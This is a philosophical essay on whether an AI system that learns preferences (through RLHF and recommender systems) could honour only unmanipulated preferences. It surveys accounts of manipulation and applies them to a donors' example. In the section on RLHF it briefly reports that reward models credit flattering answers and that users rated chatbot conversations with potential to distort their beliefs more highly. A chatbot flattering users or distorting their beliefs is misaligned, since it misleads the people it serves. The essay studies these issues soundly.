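# Can a Shared Account of Manipulation Decide Which Preferences an AI Should Honour?

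## What would it mean for an AI to honour only unmanipulated preferences?

Preference learning is any method by which an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. Streaming services use it to recommend films, and chatbot companies use it to train their systems to give answers people like. In ordinary speech, manipulation is influence by improper means short of force, such as guilt trips or misleading claims. A system that learns from people's preferences treats them the same however they were formed, so if someone wants something because of a lie, a system that helps her get it also serves the liar's aims.

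One remedy, the filter proposal, is for the AI to honour the preferences that people formed without manipulation and discount the rest. Much of its appeal is that it seems to avoid disputes about values. People who disagree about religion or the environment might still agree that lying is a bad way to change someone's mind, and an AI that relied on that agreement would not have to decide which of them is right.

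Suppose Ruth grew up in a devout household and gives a tenth of her income to missionary work, while Tom grew up in a household of activists and gives a tenth of his to a climate campaign. A fundraising film also moved each of them, as did a personalised feed of posts and videos that software selected based on what they had watched before. Each suspects that someone manipulated the other. Both use the same AI assistant to manage their money, and one month money is short. The assistant has to decide whether to protect each gift or trim it.

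### How a system learns what people want

A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another. The preferences a person shows in her choices, those she states, and those she holds on reflection do not always match.

Recommender systems, the software behind personalised feeds, work mostly from users' choices. If Ruth lingers on a video about a mission hospital, the feed offers her another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes how such systems build a profile of each user from past behaviour, often by assuming that people who behaved alike will like the same things. Platforms have largely stopped asking users for ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well.

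Chatbot developers lean more on ratings. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its steps. The developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Then people look at two of the model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such picks the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Nobody ever observes the "true" score. It is a hidden quantity that the picks are supposed to reflect, and the usual link between the two is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

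probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one. If one answer's score is higher by 1, the chance of picking it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer works in reverse, from people's choices to scores. If 88 people in 100 pick answer A, then A's score must be about 2 higher than the other answer's.

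A person can also tell the system what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a system can treat an instruction, a demonstration or a press of the off switch much as it treats a pick between two answers. In each case she chose from a set of options, and the system assumes that she chose as she did because it served what she wanted. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that it was about to do something she did not want. To allow for mistakes, the model makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its value to the person multiplied by a coefficient, β, that represents how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option.

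That coefficient covers random slips, but manipulation isn't random. If the film misled Ruth, it did so once, and she has made the same transfer every month since. A system that fits the formula to her transfers will treat their consistency as evidence of a clear preference. Ratings have the same problem. If 88 people in 100 pick an answer because it flatters them, the reward model gives that answer the same lead as if they had picked it for its accuracy.

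Better statistics do not obviously help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines the Bradley–Terry method when its assumptions fail. They fail, for example, when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can fit those preferences. The paper proves that the method still finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed pattern of picks. This is reassuring about picks, but we still have to assume that what people picked reflects what they want.

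More observation would not remove that assumption either. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both how rational a person is and what she prefers, unless the observer adds normative assumptions (assumptions about how people ought to choose). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention the extreme case of a person who always does what satisfies her preferences least. Ruth's transfers fit the hypothesis that she wants to fund missions, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that she wants not to and gets it wrong every month. Everyone rejects the second hypothesis, but the transfers do not rule it out. The filter proposal therefore cannot free an AI of all normative assumptions. At most, it can remove the ones that Ruth and Tom disagree about.

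Some evidence suggests that users' ratings do not always match what they would want on reflection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, and the researchers allow that some people may simply want to defer to a machine. The result still matters for current systems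 because human feedback remains central to training chatbots, according to Sharma and colleagues, although developers now also use material generated from written specifications.

### The argument in five steps

The underlying worry predates AI. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (online edition, 2016), asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when the wants themselves may come from a process that pre-empts the choice. His example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. By his own preferences, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, but he holds that preference only because he could not have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Nobody manipulated the fox, but his case resembles manipulation in that how a preference came about seems to bear on how much it should count.

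As an argument, the filter proposal runs as follows.

1. Some influences corrupt the preferences they produce.
2. People with opposed values can agree which influences these are.
3. An AI system can detect when such an influence has been at work.
4. A corrupted preference deserves less weight than one formed without manipulation.
5. So an AI system can choose which preferences to honour without taking sides on what is good.

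The first premise needs a line between corrupting influences and all the others, and that line is hard to draw. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect decades of research suggesting that people partly build their preferences while being asked about them. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, though the odds were identical. If even a neutral-looking question can affect the answer, no preference is free of influence, and manipulation has to mean something narrower than influence. Franklin and colleagues accordingly separate preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. The first task is therefore to establish what manipulation is, and a good place to start is whether advertising corrupts the wants it creates.

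The second premise, that people agree on what counts as manipulation, needs the most defence. It raises a philosophical question, whether anyone can identify manipulation without first deciding what is worth wanting, and an empirical one, whether people with opposed values identify the same influences as manipulative. Upbringing is the hardest case for the premise, because Ruth's parents and Tom's would each defend what they did as teaching. If the two sides cannot agree on a definition, they may still be able to agree on a written rule.

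The claim about detection is technical. The assistant can read bank transfers and messages, but it did not see the film or witness the childhood. Recommender systems are unusual because the system that would have to detect the influence also exerts it. Whether technical models of preference change can supply the missing information is a question for computer science.

The fourth premise is a moral claim that is easy to overlook. Tom may discover that the film misled him, check the facts, and still want to give the same amount. It is not obvious that the assistant should then discount his preference because of how it arose.

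Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest. If Ruth thinks that the origins of preferences matter and Tom thinks they do not, an AI that discounts preferences by their origin has taken Ruth's side, so the fourth premise needs agreement just as the second does. The filter also sorts preferences only by their history, not their content, so it cannot settle a conflict between two preferences that both pass, and it lets through a preference for something terrible if the person formed it without being manipulated.

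Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a version of this last point against preference-based training in general. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, they argue, an AI fitted to local preferences would come under pressure to help people manage their bribes, even if nobody had been manipulated. They want developers to set fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness and train AI for competence within them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's social role. Kazeev and Phan object that people whose values breach the limits may negotiate standards that endorse those values.

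This objection is strong against using the filter alone. It is weaker against using the filter as one part of a design, because Kazeev and Phan leave a wide band of legitimate trade-offs above their floor, where an AI may adapt to the people it serves. Giving a tenth of one's income to missionaries or to climate campaigners falls well inside that band, and the question of which preferences to honour remains open there.

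### Two levels of agreement

Ruth and Tom do not have object-level agreement, which is agreement on what is valuable or worth wanting. Meta-level agreement is agreement on how to tell whether a person's values are her own. They would have some of this if both accepted, for instance, that faked footage spoils a donor's decision, whether it supposedly shows a mission hospital or a flood.

Object-level agreement is hard to reach even on narrow questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports two camps on how far AI systems should restrict their answers. The camps hold different views of unfiltered "truth" and of acceptable risk. The paper describes the tension between them as "ultimately moral, not empirical", so more facts would not bring such camps together.

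The meta-level looks more promising because people can agree there without giving up any of their values. Each side also has something to gain, since the tricks that worked on Tom could work on Ruth's children. And the test can take the same form whichever way a person is pushed. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, "or vice versa", and they count her judgement as inauthentic in either case. They decline to train AI towards predetermined "good" values because, they argue, each person has to discover her own.

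Political theory has a precedent for splitting agreement into levels. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that citizens can disagree over values, beliefs and preferences while sharing what they call a meta-consensus, for example by recognising one another's disputed values as legitimate. This is close to meta-level agreement as meant here, but not the same, because Ruth might regard concern for the climate as a legitimate value and still believe that someone manipulated Tom into it.

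The same article discusses the philosopher John Rawls's hope that people with different world views could endorse the same basic principles, each for their own reasons, and uses an example from Jeremy Waldron as a warning. A Christian may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for her own beliefs, while a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because ideas should compete freely. Waldron argues that these reasons lead to slightly different kinds of toleration, which recommend different actions just when a dispute makes the principle necessary. Something similar could happen with manipulation. Ruth may object to it because it bears false witness, and Tom because it keeps people passive. Both will condemn the faked footage, but they could disagree about a truthful sermon on damnation, or a truthful school talk that leaves a child frightened about the climate.

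### Everyday manipulation and the reprogramming of minds

Philosophers use the word "manipulation" for two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics of ordinary manipulation, which one person might use on another when honest reasons have failed. They include charm, exaggeration, nagging, inducing guilt and threatening to sulk. In the literature on free will, the word usually means radically reprogramming most or all of a person's mental states, for example by brain engineering or total indoctrination. The encyclopedia calls this "global" manipulation. It appears mainly in an argument that if a victim of such reprogramming is not free, then neither is anyone in a universe where prior causes fix every event.

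The filter proposal is harder to apply to ordinary manipulation than to wholesale cases. If a neuroscientist had installed Ruth's devotion overnight, few people would insist that the assistant defer to it, and her life up to the day before would show what she had wanted until then. Ordinary manipulation leaves most of the person in place. The film that moved Ruth may have combined true facts about a hospital with swelling music and one exaggerated number, and she weighed all of it with a mind that her parents, her church and her own reading had formed, so there is no clean earlier state to restore. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation relate, so we can't assume that if reprogramming destroys freedom, guilt trips must reduce it.

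Nearly all the manipulation the filter would have to detect is the ordinary kind, and philosophers disagree over whether that consists in bypassing reason, in trickery or in pressure. Some of the ten tactics therefore count as manipulation on one account and not on another. Guilt is especially hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty for preferring a seriously immoral act may not be manipulative. Suppose the film made Ruth feel guilty about spending money on herself that could have gone to the missions. Whether that guilt was a trick or a fitting response seems to depend on whether she owed the missions anything, and she and Tom disagree about that.

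## What do the main philosophical accounts say manipulation is?

Manipulation is a way of changing what a person does that lies somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers her reasons she can assess, and coercion, such as a robber's threat, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. A definition of manipulation has to distinguish it from both, which Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the demarcation problem. Philosophers mostly test a definition by looking for counterexamples, either cases that are plainly manipulation but do not fit the definition or cases that fit but plainly are not manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk note that these judgements about what is "plain" may belong mainly to philosophers in rich Western democracies, which is a weakness in the method for anyone hoping for wide agreement.

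Four influences have worked on Ruth and Tom. The film Ruth saw claimed that a month's gift pays for an operation, though its makers knew it pays for only a small part of one. Tom's fellow campaigners have told him openly that he should feel ashamed if he gives less. Both have also watched another film about the cause, which was entirely accurate and very moving. Neither has noticed that the software behind their feeds has been putting fundraising posts near the top. The assistant cannot discount the preferences that manipulation produced until someone says which of these influences were manipulation.

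### Bypassing reason

On the bypassing account, manipulation influences people without engaging their capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version by the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The account best fits subliminal advertising as most people imagine it, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and the viewer goes out and buys a drink. According to the encyclopedia, such techniques probably don't work nearly so well in reality. The account makes manipulation easy to distinguish from persuasion, which requires the listener to think.

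Eric Cave looked for the bypass in unconscious motives. He distinguished these from a person's conscious concerns, and defined "motive manipulation" as influence that works through the unconscious motives. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) borrows his example of a reluctant theatregoer who sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, so that she turns back and they miss the play. She had decided to go, and the compulsion overrode her decision without giving her any reason against it. Cave did not claim that all manipulation works like this, and it clearly doesn't, since none of the ten everyday tactics on the encyclopedia's list, from charm to sulking, completely bypasses the target's thinking.

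Gorin's own counterexample is a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes scripture at his rallies because he needs religious voters. They conclude that he is like them and vote for him. It seems natural to say that he manipulated them, yet he did not bypass their reason, because his plan depended on their drawing an inference from what he said.

A defender of the "bypassing" view can say instead that manipulation "subverts" reason, so that the candidate used the voters' reason but corrupted how it worked. Gorin considers several versions of this reply and finds a counterexample to each. On one version, subverting someone's reason means causing a state of mind that disrupts it, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. This doesn't cover a doctor who exploits a flaw that was already there. In Gorin's example, a ninety-year-old patient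 insists on a scarce treatment that her doctor has no intention of giving her. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, and she "refuses" the treatment.

Perhaps, then, subverting a person's reason means keeping it from serving her own aims. This covers the doctor, whose patient wanted above all to live longer, but it doesn't cover the case of James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques thinks life is worth living only if God exists, so James presents him with the best arguments for atheism. Jacques accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned well, given what he believed. One could answer that reason also has the larger function of finding out what there really is reason to do, and that Jacques's reason failed at that.

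Gorin replies with the example of a candidate named Green, who cares only about global warming. She finds out from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues well for them, and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the voters, even if those policies are the right ones and people therefore voted for her on good grounds. This judgement is more doubtful than the others, because a critic of Green may object to what she played down and not to her arguments. But the point behind the example is a good one. A manipulator cares whether a reason works, and good reasons often work, so we can't tell manipulation from persuasion just by checking the quality of the reasons.

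### Influence that stays hidden

The hidden-influence account defines manipulation by whether the target can see the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that a manipulated person lacks knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online technology, turned this idea into a definition. Klenk (2021) reports in *(Online) manipulation* that they hold manipulation to be influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. On this view, persuaders and coercers both act openly. The account best fits framed statistics, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement) and a feed whose order Ruth and Tom never think about.

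A lot of manipulation happens openly, which is a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither his method nor his aim, so his case also counts against the variant on which only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. In the best-known example, from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Klenk adds an online case in which a marketing expert approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products, knows exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

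According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would answer that open influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label fits Janice's case well. Her father keeps repeating himself long after she has taken in the information, which is not how people offer reasons, and she remains free to leave.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the definition implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk finds this implausible, and he worries that it shifts responsibility to victims, who could have prevented the manipulation by paying more attention. A defender could say that trying to hide the influence is enough for manipulation, but Susser and his co-authors reject that.

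The definition does look wrong as an account of what the salesman did. But the filter proposal concerns preferences, and the buyer's alertness seems relevant to those. If Tom noticed the swelling music in a film and allowed for it, while Ruth did not, an assistant might reasonably trust his preference more than hers, though the film-makers treated them identically. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and his objection is about manipulative action. Several of the accounts that follow also define what the manipulator does, and judging what the target came to want takes a further step.

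### Trickery

On the trickery account, manipulation leads people into faulty beliefs, emotions, desires or patterns of attention. Deception is one of several ways to do this. Robert Noggle gave the account its standard form in 1996. He argued that certain norms apply to our states of mind, and that to act manipulatively is to try to make another person's states of mind fall short of them. Werner lists the norms: beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should conform to what we believe we have reason to do, and emotions should draw our attention to whatever matters most. Noggle compared the target's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator moves away from their ideal settings.

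Shakespeare's Iago is the best example for Noggle's account. He gives Othello false beliefs, but also suspicions the facts do not warrant and a jealousy out of all proportion, and it seems right to call all of these manipulation. The account also distinguishes manipulation neatly from persuasion, since a persuader tries to move the levers towards their ideal settings. Claudia Mills based the distinction on the reasons offered, arguing that a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill accepted most of Noggle's definition but added that the faults must be of a kind that is typically not in the target's own interest, or probably not in the circumstances.

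In 1996, Noggle took the ideal settings to be those the influencer himself believes are ideal, much as a lie is a statement the liar himself believes to be false. Oddly, this means that Noggle's definition does not cover what Mike does to Janice. Mike sincerely thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so he believes he moved the lever to the right place.

The hardest cases for the trickery account, however, are those in which nobody is tricked. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who tells his wife to eat the food he has cooked or he will hurt himself. If he means it, she believes something true and her alarm is appropriate. Nagging and peer pressure also seem to work without inducing any faulty state of mind. In another of Klenk's counterexamples, the manager of a school cafeteria puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it because he wants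 them to eat better. He isn't trying to make them choose badly, and if they choose for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect.

### Pressure

Those cases are central to the pressure account, which says that some manipulation is non-coercive pressure. In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, so the doctor did not coerce her, but refusing would have been awkward. On this account, influence runs along a scale from persuasion, which involves no pressure, to coercion, which involves irresistible pressure, with manipulation in between. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put the upper limit of manipulation at the point where the incentives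 become so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them.

Marcia Baron also describes forms of manipulation that consist of pressure, but she is more interested in the character of the person who applies it. She suggests that manipulativeness is a vice of excess in how far, by what means and for what ends one tries to influence other people. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. A trickster and a nag both overstep, which explains why they strike us as similar. Her account is less useful as a definition. The encyclopedia points out that someone who keeps giving sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is also guilty of excess, but he isn't manipulating her.

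The pressure account also has counterexamples. Iago manipulates Othello without penalizing him for refusing to be jealous, and framed statistics can manipulate people without any penalty too. Most writers who defend the account accept this and claim only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation, not necessary.

The border with persuasion is also less clear than the scale suggests. Telling someone about a real drawback of her choice gives her a reason. Mike does this if Janice's parents really would lie awake, but if he is putting on a show of distress to stop her, he is creating the drawback himself. Similarly, Tom's friends may be telling him what they can't help thinking of a campaigner who gives less, or they may be threatening him with contempt to keep the money coming.

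### Interfering with reasons, or not caring about them

Recent writers have tried to keep the idea that manipulation works against reason while dropping the claim that it bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that to manipulate someone is to interfere intentionally with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello through Othello's own thinking. Including wrong reasons lets Renzo count benevolent manipulation. The pupils in the cafeteria may have reason to choose the salad, but they choose it because of where it was placed. On this account, persuasion differs from manipulation because it helps people respond to their reasons.

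One difficulty is that "reasons" may mean several things. The encyclopedia distinguishes moral reasons from prudential ones, and objective reasons from those a person has from her own point of view. It says the approach is hard to assess until its defenders specify which they mean. If the film made Ruth give to the missions when she could have saved for old age, her gift may have fit her religious reasons but gone against her prudential ones. Gorin's Green also looks like a hard case for this approach. Her voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for that reason, so it is difficult to see where they fell short.

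Klenk's own account does cover Green. In the version of 2021, a person tries to manipulate another if two conditions hold:

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may still care whether his target has such reasons. The cafeteria manager knows that the pupils have excellent reasons to eat salad, but he did not choose the salad's position to show them any. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by asking what the influencer would have done if his method had turned out to show the listener no reasons. A persuader would have chosen another method, while a manipulator would have carried on if it worked. Klenk compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk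 that disregards whether it is true. Green may happen to give good arguments, just as a bullshitter may happen to speak the truth.

This one idea covers the guilt trip, the husband's threat and the scripture-quoting candidate. It also avoids an absurd result that may follow from the simpler view that manipulators are people who don't care about their targets. A marketer whose poster accurately lists the benefits of a new medicine may not care about the people who read it, but he doesn't manipulate them, because the poster shows them their reasons for taking the medicine.

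Klenk's account makes manipulation a very wide concept. Parents who distract a toddler or lovers who charm each other often choose what works without considering whether it reveals reasons. Klenk accepts that they manipulate and says that there is often nothing wrong with it. A more serious problem for deciding which preferences to honour is that the account depends so heavily on the influencer's attitude. Imagine two fundraisers who show Ruth the same accurate film. One chose it because it explains what the hospital does. The other chose it because it raised the most money in trials, and he would have used a misleading film just as readily. Only the second man manipulates on Klenk's account, but Ruth sees the same pictures and forms the same preference in both cases. Klenk says outright that his definition does not cover what it is to be manipulated, so we can't use it to decide which of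 her preferences to discount.

### Why emotional appeals are hard to place

The accurate film is a hard case for every account. If only facts and arguments count as reasons, then any film that moves people manipulates them. So do graphic warnings about smoking that tell smokers nothing new, and so does anyone who asks a bully to imagine being bullied. The encyclopedia treats these results as clear signs that such a view is too strict. Even dressing up for an interview would be suspect on this view, because one smart outfit is almost no evidence of what a person is like from day to day.

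A broader idea of reason includes emotions that respond to how things are. Jongepier and Klenk point out that anger is a rational response to injustice, and compassion for a sick child presumably is too. But anyone who adopts this idea must then say which emotional appeals respond to how things are and which distort it. As the encyclopedia remarks, this is close to the question the idea of "bypassing reason" was meant to answer.

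On the trickery account, an appeal to emotion is fair if the emotion is appropriate in kind and strength. One of Klenk's examples suggests that this is not enough. A politician makes sexist remarks to provoke protests from his opponents, which he expects will rally his supporters and win over undecided voters. He uses his opponents' anger even though it is entirely appropriate. The political theorist Keith Dowding looks instead at whether the speaker is sincere. In his ideal conditions for democratic persuasion, people do not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This rules out the sceptic who quotes scripture. The condition is harsh, though, because it also seems to rule out a fundraiser who no longer feels anything after showing the same truthful film a hundred times.

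Klenk allows that feelings can reveal reasons. A shot of a crowded ward may give Ruth a better sense than a figure would of how badly the hospital needs money. Whether the shot was persuasion then depends on why the film-makers chose it, which can't be determined from the film alone. On the hidden-influence account, it depends on whether Ruth noticed, or could easily have noticed, how the music and editing were affecting her. The film raises the least difficulty for the pressure account, because nobody will think worse of Ruth if she watches it and gives nothing.

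### One definition, two, or none

Since trickery and pressure each explain what the other leaves out, the obvious move is to combine them. Joel Rudinow did so in 1978. He first took manipulation to be an attempt to influence someone by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that is supposed to leave the person unable to resist, so he settled on influence by "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness". This definition fits many cases, but it doesn't explain what deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses have in common, or why we have a single word for both. According to the encyclopedia, we should try seriously to find a common element before concluding that there are simply two kinds of manipulation.

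In his 2025 book, Noggle now argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure induces a different kind of mistake, akrasia or weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgement. A father makes this mistake if he buys his son a new phone on the fortieth request while still thinking that he shouldn't. Persuasion can also lead people into error, but it does not depend on doing so.

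The proposal depends on the claim that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, which Shlomo Cohen has questioned. One reason to doubt it is that the patient in the 1986 example may have calmly judged that keeping her doctor's goodwill was worth taking an unnecessary pill. The father may likewise decide that peace in the house is worth the cost of a phone. If so, neither acted against their better judgement, yet someone seems to have manipulated them. Noggle could reply that the doctor and the son merely changed the options on offer, as a bargainer does, but then he could no longer count as manipulation some of the cases that he brought in weakness of will to explain. He has not given up the theory, and returns to its main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026).

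Cohen, in a 2025 book, gives up the search for a definition and argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, which applies to things according to how closely they resemble clear examples rather than whether they meet a fixed set of conditions. He centres the concept on a metaphor he calls "mechanification". We speak of manipulation, he argues, when someone seems to operate another person like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on several features, no particular set of which is required. They include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects the target does not want, and a departure from what we would expect in the situation. On this account, some cases are clearly manipulation and others clearly are not, with no boundary between them.

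This makes sense of the many counterexamples, because any single feature that a philosopher makes a requirement will be missing from some clear case. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains to show that the lack of a boundary need not be a serious problem. There are no exact conditions for being a mountain either, but people still study and climb them. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) also starts from the view that there is no single definition. It offers a working one, influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, which it says covers many cases.

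Cohen's concept of manipulation is wide enough to include setting a shy guest at ease by means other than reasons, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. If he is right, knowing that manipulation produced a preference is not enough for the assistant to conclude that anything went wrong. It would also have to know which of those features were present.

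### The accounts applied to Ruth and Tom

None of these philosophers discussed Ruth and Tom, but the table applies their definitions to the four influences. It assumes that the makers of the misleading film knew the claim was false and that Ruth could not easily have checked it.

| Account | False claim about what gifts achieve | Open guilt from peers | Truthful but moving film | Feed order neither notices |
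|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, if "bypass" is literal, because Ruth reasons from the claim | No, if literal, because Tom can weigh what they say | No, unless all appeals to feeling bypass reason | Yes, so far as the order itself has an effect |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | Depends on what the viewer could easily notice | Yes, unless knowing that software ranks posts is enough |
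| Trickery (Noggle 1996) | Yes | Depends on whether the peers think the guilt excessive | No, if the makers think the feeling fits | Depends on whether anyone meant to misdirect attention |
| Pressure | No, not as pressure | Yes, if they make contempt the price of giving less | No | No |
| Interference (Renzo) | Yes | Depends on whether they mean the guilt to distort his response to his reasons | Depends on whether the makers mean the feeling to crowd out other reasons | Depends on whether anyone intended to interfere |
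| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Depends on whether they chose guilt to show him his reasons | Depends on why the makers chose it | Yes, if whoever set the order disregarded users' reasons |
| Deception or weakness (Rudinow) | Yes | Depends on whether they target a supposed weakness | No, unless it targets a supposed weakness | Depends on whether anyone targets a supposed weakness |
| Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Yes | Depends on whether the guilt is misplaced or he gives in against his better judgement | No, unless it works through a misplaced feeling or a weak will | Depends on whether it works by making them attend to the wrong things |

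Six of the eight accounts count the false claim as manipulation. The two exceptions, the pressure and bypassing accounts, matter little, because defenders of the pressure account mostly accept that manipulation has other forms, and few people would now defend bypassing in its literal sense. Some writers would call the claim deception rather than manipulation, but a preference that rests on a lie is suspect either way. The agreement is real, but it concerns the influence for which an assistant least needs a theory of manipulation, because checking whether the film's claims were true would be enough.

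The two accounts contradict each other about the guilt. On the hidden-influence account, Tom's friends did not manipulate him, because they did everything in the open. On the pressure account they did, if they made their contempt the penalty for giving less. No further fact about Tom or his friends would reconcile the accounts, because they disagree about what the word "manipulation" means. The disagreement is not between Tom's values and Ruth's either. If Ruth's congregation had shamed her in the same way, each account would judge the congregation as it judges Tom's friends. This is mildly encouraging for the filter proposal, because both accounts at least treat the two sides alike. But Ruth and Tom could want the same thing from a test and still disagree about how to apply it to either of them.

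For the truthful film and the feed, most of the verdicts depend on details. Some concern the target, such as what Ruth noticed or whether Tom acted against his better judgement. More concern the influencer, which makes the feed hard to judge. If software arrived at the order of the posts by trying out arrangements and keeping whatever held people's attention, perhaps nobody intended any particular effect on Ruth or Tom. Accounts that require an intention would then have no grounds for calling the feed manipulative, while Klenk could still point to the designers' lack of care. But the order of the posts had the same effect on both of them whether or not somebody planned it.

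Cohen would replace the table's yes and no with degrees. The feed is not transparent, and it may exploit a weakness for whatever is most vivid, but many people now expect feeds to select what they see, which makes it a less clear case of manipulation. The guilt is fully transparent, but it intrudes further on Tom's thinking. An assistant that followed Cohen would have to decide how much of each feature is enough to reduce a preference's weight, and by how much, because it could not sort Ruth's and Tom's preferences into manipulated and unmanipulated ones.

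## Can manipulation be identified without first deciding what is worth wanting?

Tom eats meat. Suppose a vegan friend shows him genuine footage of a slaughterhouse and tells him he ought to feel guilty. He does feel guilty, and he starts buying lentils. Ruth believes that God gave people animals to eat, and she thinks the friend manipulated him. The friend thinks she helped him see something true. The two women agree about everything that happened in the conversation, so more facts about it would not settle whether it was manipulation.

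### The circularity objection

On the trickery account, a guilt trip is manipulation because it makes someone feel inappropriate or excessive guilt. To apply this to Tom, an assistant would have to reason as follows.

1. The friend manipulated Tom if she led him into a faulty emotion.
2. Guilt is faulty if the person did nothing wrong, or if the guilt is out of proportion to what he did.
3. So whether Tom's guilt is faulty depends on whether eating meat is wrong, and how wrong.
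4. People with opposed values answer that question differently.
5. So they will also disagree about whether the friend manipulated him.

This is the circularity objection to the filter proposal. In Tom's case, we have to decide what is good before we can identify the manipulation, and the proposal was meant to let us avoid that decision.

The objection applies to more than guilt. Werner points out that people can disagree about whether Noggle's norms for beliefs, desires and emotions are right, and about how to apply them. Ruth and the vegan might both accept that emotions should draw attention to what matters most, yet disagree about whether an animal's suffering is what matters most about Tom's meal. Even accurate information can raise the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste. A shopper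 who cares most about taste could complain that the labels distract people from what matters.

Definitions that refer to reasons also depend on a prior judgement about what is worth wanting. The footage helped Tom respond to his reasons if he has strong reason to stop eating meat, and hindered him if he has none.

The objection applies much less to beliefs about matters of fact. Ruth and the vegan can find out whether the footage is genuine without discussing whether anyone should eat meat.

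### Taking "wrong" out of the definition

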